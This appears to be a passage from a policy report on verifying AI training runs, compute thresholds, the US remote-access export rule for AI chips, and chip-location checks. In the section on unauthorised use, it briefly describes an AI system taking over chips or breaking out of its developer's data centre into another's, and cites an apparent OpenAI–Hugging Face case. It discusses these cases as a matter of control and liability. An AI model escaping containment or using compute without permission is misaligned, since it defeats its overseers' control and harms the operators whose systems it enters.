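4. For each fingerprint, the developer produces the transcript of the run it came from, and the inspectors check that the transcript leads to weights with that fingerprint.
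5. The inspectors pick segments of the transcript at random. For each one, they load the saved weights from its start, repeat the training on the declared data and compare the result with the next saved copy.

Without the last step, a dishonest developer could attach an invented training history to real weights. It might claim, for example, that a model had trained on half as many tokens as it really had. The repeated segment would then end with different weights from the ones the developer saved. Chips do not always round numbers the same way, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a clever forger would try to stay within that tolerance.

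Repeating a few segments takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If the developer divides the Llama run into 1,000 equal segments, repeating 30 of them takes 3% of the original computation. If the developer has lied about a tenth of the segments, there is a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance that the 30 include at least one of those. If the developer has lied about only five segments, the chance of detection falls to 14%, but those segments make up only 0.5% of the run. The test is therefore better for enforcing a threshold based on size than a rule against some small but dangerous set of training data.

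Developers will not want inspectors to take away their weights or data. Shavit proposes repeating the segments in a data centre that both sides trust, so that the weights and data need not leave the building. The first step is a harder problem because it depends on the chip's firmware. Nvidia could add the logging to new chips even if their owners objected, but owners of existing chips could refuse the update. An owner with physical access may also be able to tamper with the logs.

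### Showing that no run is missing

Shavit's fingerprints also help with undeclared runs, because a developer cannot explain a fingerprint from a run it never reported without revealing the run. For a chip register, CNAS recommended inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year. At that rate, inspectors would sample about 18 chips on average from a cluster of 36,000. If the logs covered the whole year, a run that used the entire cluster would be very hard to hide. But this calculation includes only registered chips with working logs. Finding unregistered chips takes other methods, such as satellite images.

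Most chips today have no such logs. Erben and colleagues suggest four substitutes that need no new hardware. Cloud providers could identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify account holders. Regulators could keep a database of large clusters and their owners, and question anyone who has enough chips for a large run but has declared none. They could also look for models that perform too well for their declared size, and protect employees who report violations.

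A database of clusters narrows the search for undeclared training runs, but a large cloud company runs thousands of jobs at once, and any of them could be part of such a run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose. Dean and Larsen designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it would also suit a training-run register. Auditors could compare the logged chip-hours with the total that the company's registered chips can supply, and ask about any shortfall.

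Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Even then, a company with a million H100s could misreport 43 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A 10²⁵ run takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, so the company could hide six of them in a month, or one 10²⁶ run in about seven weeks. A company with 36,000 chips could misreport only about 1.6 million chip-hours a month, and would need more than four months to hide a single 10²⁵ run.

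### The developer's duty and the provider's evidence

Run registers make developers responsible for declaring training runs because only the developer reliably knows which jobs belong to the same model, how many parameters the model has and whether more training will follow. A cloud provider may see only that a customer kept the provider's chips in use.

The AI Act puts the duty to declare on the developer, but other companies hold much of the evidence that could expose a false declaration. At Tydal, Anthropic would have to declare a large run, while Volta would know how many chips it had supplied and for how long, and Bitdeer would have the power readings. Cloud providers are best placed to contradict a developer because, as Erben and colleagues note, they could estimate the size of a run from their workload data. Erben and colleagues also warn that it is unclear whether EU regulators have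 the legal authority to obtain this data, and that providers may refuse to share it to protect their customers' secrets.

A developer can also divide the evidence of a training run among cloud companies. If it spreads a run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over three of them, each sees about 3.3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The regulator would have to add up their records, which works only if all three identify the customer in the same way. This would be difficult if the developer used a differently named subsidiary in each country.

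A developer that owns its chips has no independent provider. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on TPUs in its own data centres, so its billing records would be internal documents, and an auditor would have to get outside evidence from power companies, suppliers or inspections. A rule for cloud providers would therefore be most useful against developers who rent chips, including newer companies without data centres, and least useful against the companies with the most chips.

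### Whether 10²⁶ still marks the frontier

Thresholds are based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most computing power to train. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that strain this assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

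Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations does not count as a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore have released most of its 2026 models without the report that the law requires for each new frontier model. The law probably still applies to the company, because its largest models may well exceed that threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with this and suggests that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations.

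The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can still cover models that use much less than 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because they thought 10²⁵ would catch too many older and less risky models. Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against that change. It would have removed the automatic presumption from most of a leading developer's 2026 models, and the Commission would have had to classify each of them another way.

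The figures also weaken one of the checks on false declarations. Kaplan found that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator who used such estimates to look for models that perform too well for their declared compute might have investigated Anthropic even if its declaration was accurate. An unusually good result can be a sign of a hidden run, but it can equally come from a better algorithm, which the developer has commercial reasons to keep secret.

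According to backslashN, the news is bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 80 days on 36,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, and those chips would be less than 0.2% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nesov replies that the danger depends on which capability is at issue. He supposes that an earlier Fable model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third, so matching that model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a fair defence of the threshold for now, but another threefold improvement would put an equally capable model well below it.

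Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, though this would cover many more models. Erben and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, in which the threshold stays one order of magnitude below the largest known run and so rises as runs grow. The right choice depends on the register's purpose. A regulator that wants early warning of new capabilities can let the threshold rise with the largest runs. One that wants to identify everyone who can build a model of a given strength has to lower it, and will eventually have more entries than it can examine.

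### Thresholds as a first filter

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate the size of a run before it starts, outsiders may be able to check the estimate, and small companies fall below the threshold because large runs are expensive. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, so the threshold does not have to be perfect. SB 53 builds the threshold into its definition of a frontier model, so errors in the threshold are harder to correct.

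Other measures track capability more closely but are available later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies set limits partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but scored lower on an index of capabilities (137 versus 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

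Kaplan prefers a combination that includes capability benchmarks and resident outside auditors. Benchmarks would have ranked o3 correctly, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. A register meant to give notice before training still needs a quantity known in advance, and the planned amount of computation is the most practical one available.

### Registering models or developers

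A government could instead register finished models. Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors called in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models. China already requires companies to file many generative AI services with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. A released model has a name, a supplier and users who can test it, so its registry entry is easier to check than a claim about past computation. But a registry of released models misses those that a company keeps for internal use, which may be its most capable. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the registry will not show who has the copies.

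Registering developers instead of training runs avoids much of the work of calculating compute. A registered company would report on all its advanced models, whatever their size, so a more efficient algorithm would not take any of them out of scope. There are also far fewer leading developers than training runs, and the list of them changes less often. New York's filing requirement is a step in this direction, though it still uses 10²⁶ operations to decide who counts as a frontier developer.

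It is hard to choose a test that covers newcomers. California's and New York's revenue threshold of $500 million suits companies that sell AI products, but a well-funded start-up can train a very large model before it has sold anything, and a state laboratory may never have revenue. Spending on computing power would be a better test, and a chip register could supply part of the evidence. Under that test, a company that bought 36,000 accelerators would have to register as a developer even if it had no product and had not declared a training run. If it rented them, the cloud provider would have to supply its name.

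## Legal duties on chip holders and remote users

A state can enforce a duty to register chips or declare training runs only against those it can punish. States mostly claim the power to punish conduct on their own territory and conduct by their citizens and companies abroad. The United States also claims jurisdiction over certain products, wherever they end up.

### Territory, nationality and product

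Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A government can regulate any data centre inside its borders, whoever owns the chips, because its officials can enter the building and its courts can seize the contents. Malaysia's planned disclosure law will rely on territorial jurisdiction, as would a Norwegian rule for the site at Tydal. But neither country could easily punish a customer in Shanghai who rented the chips remotely and had no local office or assets.

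A state can bind its own people and companies even when they are in other countries. In October 2022 the United States restricted Americans' dealings in advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world. The restrictions applied even to dealings involving no product under US export rules, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

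The American Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, also cover many American goods wherever they are and whoever holds them, and some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American design software or manufacturing equipment, so the regulations apply to the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The National Law Review (2026) explains that a covered chip stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

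The Bosch case shows how far this jurisdiction extends. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company shipped about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without an American licence. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Bosch had reported the violations itself, which a company with a large American business has good reason to do. For a small cloud company with no American assets, losing its supply of chips is a greater threat than a fine.

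BIS applies the same logic to some Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A cloud company in Singapore would have to take the warning seriously, but a data centre in China could probably ignore it.

The table applies these grounds to four kinds of controller.

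| Controller | Example | Who can place a duty on it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic owner | An American developer with chips in Texas | The United States, by territory and nationality |
| Foreign host or holder | A Malaysian cloud company with Nvidia chips | Malaysia, by territory and nationality; the United States, through the chips |
| Foreign tenant | A Chinese company that rents those chips | China, by nationality; other states mainly through the cloud company |
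| Intruder | A hacker or AI system that uses them without permission | Any state that can find and arrest the person responsible |

A domestic owner is bound if the legislature has created a duty, but a foreign tenant is much harder to reach. Under its plan with Aolani Cloud, ByteDance would hold no chips in Malaysia, so a duty on holders would not cover it. The United States can put foreign companies on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to export to them. American officials have reportedly wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). But the list covers only the companies it names, and a general rule for tenants has to work through the companies that supply and operate the chips.

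### The remote-access rule

BIS brought such a rule into force on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It added that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

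The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. It requires suppliers to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips and servers if they know that the data centre receiving them provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures) to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. For brevity, the examples below use Chinese companies.

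The tenant's nationality therefore determines whether a licence is needed, but the supplier or the operator must get it. BIS will consider each application on its merits. That is more lenient than its presumption of denial for most direct sales to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule applies to data centres everywhere except the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips in a Texas data centre have not left the country, so there is no export to license. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s there without triggering section 744.24, although American officials have far more power over that data centre than over one in Malaysia.

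### Twelve million TPP in chips and days

At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold. So are 334 of the newer B200s, which would fit in five racks of 72. If Aolani's 500 racks hold B200s, they would exceed it more than 100 times over. The threshold is also lower than the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have imported without a licence under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

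The threshold also shows how long such a cluster would need for a large training run. Dividing 12 million TPP by the bit length gives the cluster's speed with sixteen-bit numbers:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They need about 386 days to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten and a half years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws. Eight-bit arithmetic would halve both times.

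The rule and the training thresholds therefore apply to different parties. Anthropic could quickly pass 10²⁵ FLOP at Tydal, but Tydal's operator would not need a licence under section 744.24, provided Anthropic was not training or supplying models for Chinese companies there. A Chinese retailer that rented 800 H100s in Norway to run a customer-service chatbot would trigger the rule without training anything. A Chinese developer could fall under both by renting about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and releasing the model in Europe.

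A low threshold makes it harder for a tenant to stay below it by splitting work across sites. A developer would need 48 data centres to match a cluster of 36,000 H100s with no more than 757 chips at each site.

The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one. A purely digital link is enough, so an operator cannot reduce the capacity counted by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among five connected buildings. It is less clear how the definition applies if the customer rents from five unrelated operators and connects the chips with its own software. The sites might then count as linked, but each operator would see only its own share of the capacity.

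Lawyers also describe the count differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on the combined access of all covered companies at a site. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would together exceed the limit. Katten describes a separate limit for each company and advises operators to track computing power by customer group. The difference matters most at large sites. At the Malaysian data centre that Epoch AI studied, 758 H100s would be only 0.13% of the computing power.

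### Checking the customer's customers

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which would normally give suppliers a reason not to ask. Export law already limits this tactic by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, as the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. Section 744.24 goes further by specifying what suppliers should find out.

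A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. The checks have to cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular destination or customer, and the requirement then applies regardless of what the company knows.

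This presumption puts pressure on operators who do not know their users, who may include Malaysia's colocation companies. A data centre that cannot supply the information may lose access to new chips, because its supplier would have to get a licence or refuse the sale. This gives operators a commercial reason to require customer disclosure in their contracts.

The checks must also cover more than the customer who signs the contract. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A start-up in Singapore could fall under the rule by renting 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese carmaker. The data centre might see only a Singaporean company with Singaporean shareholders. To find the carmaker, it would have to ask what the model was for and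 be able to check the answer.

These checks would produce records that name the remote users, which a register of chip owners and locations does not. But chip makers, server companies and dealers would each hold only some of the records, and most of the information would come from operators who want to buy more chips. If one tenant gave three operators different accounts of its ownership, BIS would notice only after requesting the files and comparing them.

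### How the duty passes to later holders

Export controls traditionally apply when goods move. A supplier gets permission to ship, and the regulator then has fewer opportunities to intervene. Section 744.24 deals with this by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that export law already uses for certain changes within a foreign country. A chip can therefore need a new licence without leaving its rack. Suppose that the following happens in Norway:

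1. A server maker ships 2,000 H100s to a cloud company whose customers are all European. It needs no licence under section 744.24, but it must tell the cloud company that a later change to a restricted use would need one.
2. The cloud company fails, and another company buys the servers where they stand.
3. The new owner rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer.

In the third step, the new owner makes a transfer and needs a licence from BIS, even though it imported nothing and had no dealings with the server maker. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the control applies whether or not the person who possesses the chips took part in the original transaction. WilmerHale says the duty falls on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. The section makes no exception for American companies' data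 centres abroad.

It is less clear how this duty applies to a host that owns no chips. At Tydal, Bitdeer's subsidiary will house Volta's machines, which could count as a kind of possession. But Volta will choose the customers, so Volta would be the one to change how the machines are used. The duty fits Volta better, although a cautious host would want its tenant to promise not to serve restricted companies.

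The rule gives BIS something similar to a lender's registered claim, since both can bind a later buyer who never agreed to them. A Norwegian court may help a lender recover its collateral, but courts do not normally enforce another state's regulatory penalties. Against a foreign holder with no American business, BIS would therefore have to rely mostly on its power over future supplies.

The notices in step one make the duty fairer, because they warn a buyer about a rule it might not know about. However, suppliers must provide them only for shipments on or after 19 November 2026. Operators who already had chips received no warning, and nothing on an older chip would show a second-hand buyer that its use was restricted.

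### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a penalty that works only if they need more American chips. An operator with all the hardware it wants for the next three years might take the risk.

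The legal basis for this deadline is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The rule requires data centres that provide "significant" computing power to get a licence but does not specifically define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the threshold of 12 million TPP in mind.

The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. A company such as ByteDance could use the exception to rent a large cluster for TikTok's recommendations. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power is involved and what checks the supplier has made.

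These reports would in effect be a small register of declared uses, and they would share a weakness with a register of training runs, because the supplier and the operator may have to rely on what the customer tells them the chips are computing. The same hardware can run a recommender system or a language model, and a tenant could switch between them overnight.

Katten also found a conflict between the regulation, which exempts recommender systems from the licence requirement, and BIS's introduction to the rule, which says data centres already serving these systems will need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

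### Five countries and a monthly report

Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips' use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users unusually high there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. BIS had approved the Emirati government and certain companies in July to receive AI chips without a licence.

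The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month's shipments by the first business day of the next month. According to The National Law Review, each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users. It also includes the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

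This requirement comes closer to a chip register than any other in the rule. BIS will learn, for example, that 4,000 B200s went to an American company's data centre in Johor. But the reports do not have to include serial numbers, so BIS cannot use them to identify individual chips. The reports will also omit chips that arrived before November 2026, unless someone transfers them again.

The exemption makes sense because an American parent has assets and executives within reach of American courts, so BIS can accept a report where it would otherwise demand a licence. It also means that two neighbouring data centres in Johor with the same chips and customers may have different duties because of where their parents are based. However, section 744.24 applies to either one if it rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company.

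### Whether Commerce had the power

BIS held in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover computing services, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The customer sends in a program and gets back the results, while the machine stays where it is.

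BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, when section 744.23 began requiring a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. In the introduction to the new rule, BIS asserts that this requirement always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user was such a company, with more than half of the centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

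Unlike the new control, this older one depends on the tenant's share of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company with 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s has 60% of the computing power, so it falls under BIS's reading of section 744.23, though it is well below the new control's threshold of 12 million TPP. A Chinese company with 10,000 of 36,000 H100s is far above that threshold but has only 28% of the computing power.

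Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals "significant but contestable", and a defendant could cite BIS's own record to contest them. In October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing and was still considering how to respond. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) reads this as an acknowledgement that the controls then in force did not cover rentals. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS told genuine data-centre operators they could go on using their chips if they otherwise complied with the regulations, which could reasonably have reassured an operator with a large Chinese tenant.

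BIS's best argument for the new section is that it regulates chips and not services. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and BIS has long attached conditions to the use of exported goods. Section 744.24 does the same. The argument is strong when a supplier ships servers that it knows a Chinese developer will use, because a physical export takes place and BIS is restricting its purpose.

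The legal basis for these duties is weaker when an operator already has the chips and accepts a new customer. The chips don't move or change owner, so the only new event is the service, which BIS had placed outside its rules since 2009. A court could therefore uphold the duties on suppliers but reject those on later holders. A chip register that used the same legal mechanism to bind second-hand buyers would have the same problem, unless Congress had clearly authorised it.

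WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed changing. That support weakens the case that BIS already had this power but does not disprove it, because an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

### The bills in Congress

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). BIS would no longer have to describe a rental as a transfer. The Act's wording might also allow rules for chips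 inside the United States, which section 744.24 does not cover.

The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the bill has not become law and will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment reports opposition from industry groups and from foreign governments, which are wary of such a broad American power over an international service. By contrast, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends broadening the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure.

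The AI Overwatch Act has better prospects. Its main purpose is to block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others of similar power, for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

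The Act is not yet law, and the White House could still press for changes. If the remote-access provisions are enacted, they would give BIS a much firmer basis for controlling future rentals. They would do less to support its claim that some past rentals were illegal, because a defendant could argue that Congress would not have needed to act if the older rule had covered those rentals.

### Use without permission

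A licence rule covers access that an operator has chosen to provide. An intruder instead steals a password or exploits a software flaw. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but prosecutors must identify the hacker and find a state willing to arrest them. An AI system that takes over chips on its own cannot be prosecuted, because it is not a legal person. Any enforceable duty must therefore fall on a lawful operator that could have prevented or stopped the use.

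Section 744.24 offers little help here. An operator that has not noticed a break-in does not know that it is serving anyone, though it would be hard for the operator to claim this if it found the intruder and left the connection open. The threshold is also much too high. A server with eight H100s has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the threshold, and an AI system may need only one or a few such servers to keep running.

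BIS has used a more suitable duty elsewhere. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. One condition is that the recipient rigorously checks its customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). The duty falls on the company that will have the chips and concerns people with whom that company has no contract.

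Which operator should carry such a duty depends on how the unauthorised user got in:

| Route to the chips | Best-placed operator | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer account | Cloud provider | Notice unusual use and suspend the account |
| Rental under a false identity | Cloud provider | Check identity and ownership before granting access |
| Break-in at a company that owns its chips | That company | Secure its network and account for every job |
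| AI system misusing its developer's own chips | Developer | Limit the system's permissions and monitor its jobs |

The host is a poor choice for all four. Bitdeer could cut the power at Tydal, but that would stop both an intruder's program and Anthropic's, and Bitdeer could not tell them apart. A power cut is most useful as a last resort when the cloud provider has lost control of its own systems.

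If an AI system breaks out of its developer's data centre and into someone else's, the developer should carry the main duty. In the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, OpenAI had set up the test and could have contained it, while Hugging Face was the victim. OpenAI is also an American company, so jurisdiction would be straightforward. This approach does not work if a stranger runs a copy of a model whose weights are public, because the original developer cannot switch that copy off. The duty then has to return to whoever operates the chips.

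No operator can promise that nobody will break in, so a realistic duty would require reasonable security, regular comparison of the chips' activity with authorised jobs, and prompt reporting of any unexplained use. Dean and Larsen's proposed job log would supply the records for this comparison. But on a cluster of 36,000 H100s, their 6% margin of error equals the capacity of 2,160 chips, nearly three times the amount that triggers the remote-access rule.

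## Checking that a registered chip is where the record says

A register entry can be accurate when filed and wrong a week later, and even a visit may not expose the error. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

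Location verification means checking both that a chip is the one in the registry entry and that it is at the recorded address. Inspectors can count the chips on site, request a signed statement of identity from each chip (attestation), or time a signal's round trip to the chip.

### Counting chips on site

Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, before inspectors visit a site, the company sends them an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet them. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, test that the equipment works and look for replaced labels. In a stronger version, they switch on a chip and request a cryptographic signature from it, which a replica could not produce.

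A modest sample is enough to expose a large diversion. If replicas have replaced 1,800 of a site's 36,000 chips, or 5%, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one replica. If only 100 chips have been replaced, the chance falls to about 15%.

Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has export filings that list quantities and end users, but these cover past shipments and do not show what a building contains today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point to an exception for approved data centres, known as Validated End Users, which had to keep such logs and report twice a year. But the November 2026 remote-access rule removed that programme, according to Holland & Knight. A chip register would give inspectors a current list of the chips each site should contain.

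Video inspections cost less than visits, but AI-generated footage could replace the real feed. An auditor can make this harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest having owners send in randomly chosen chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, too little time to bring it back from another country first. They expect little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s found that technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. That is less than a tenth of the failure rate CNAS assumed, so an owner would find it harder to pass off working chips as dead.

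### What a chip's signature establishes

In attestation, a chip uses its private key to sign a statement about its identity and current firmware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the firmware with an approved version. If the signature is valid, the firmware matches, and nobody has extracted the key, the verifier can be fairly confident that the statement came from a genuine chip with a known configuration.

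However, the signature doesn't show where the chip is. A chip that a smuggler has moved from Johor to Shenzhen still has its key and can sign the same statement there. A verifier could check the server's network address, but whoever runs the server can disguise it.

### Timing a signal

Signal timing adds a physical limit, because no signal travels faster than light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes such delay-based schemes as the most promising approach. A check has four steps:

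1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature matches the registered chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops the holder from preparing a reply in advance. The signature stops another machine, closer to the server, from replying in the chip's place. Since the signal travels both ways,

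greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so the chip is at most ½ × 0.01 × 300,000 = 1,500 km away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a limit of 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer, because radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light. The round trip also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 150 km to the larger limit.

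If the landmark is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 km. This rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. It does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 1,500 km. Grunewald also uses a Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and explains that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

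A slow reply proves much less. The network may be congested, the signal may have taken an indirect route, or the holder may have added a delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) treats round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because a host can lengthen it but cannot reduce it below the time the signal needs. An honest holder can narrow down a chip's location only if a landmark is close enough. If the closest one is 3,000 km away, even the fastest possible reply leaves a very large area where the chip could be.

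### How precise timing can be

Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. If measurements from two landmarks 1,800 km apart show that a chip is within 1,000 km of each, the chip must be in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 870 km long. A third landmark could shrink that area further.

A verifier can also estimate a chip's most likely location instead of calculating only its greatest possible distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one method, which uses past measurements from each landmark to find the location that best fits all the delays. O'Gara and colleagues hope that such checks would let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips.

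Estimates are usually tighter than light-speed limits but easier to spoof. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This would mislead a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds, but it could not make a distant chip appear to be within a correctly calculated light-speed limit. Export enforcers could use estimates to decide which sites to examine and the light-speed limit to rule out a country. Either method fails if an adversary takes over the landmarks.

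*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports tests that used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. The tests placed a newer B200 within 44 km. The method recognises a chip by its physical traits instead of a manufacturer's key, so it could cover rented chips that offer their users no attestation. However, its guarantees are weaker, and it suits hosts that cooperate.

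*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of timing at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. It may not even distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor. If a register lists street addresses, confirming them would still require visits.

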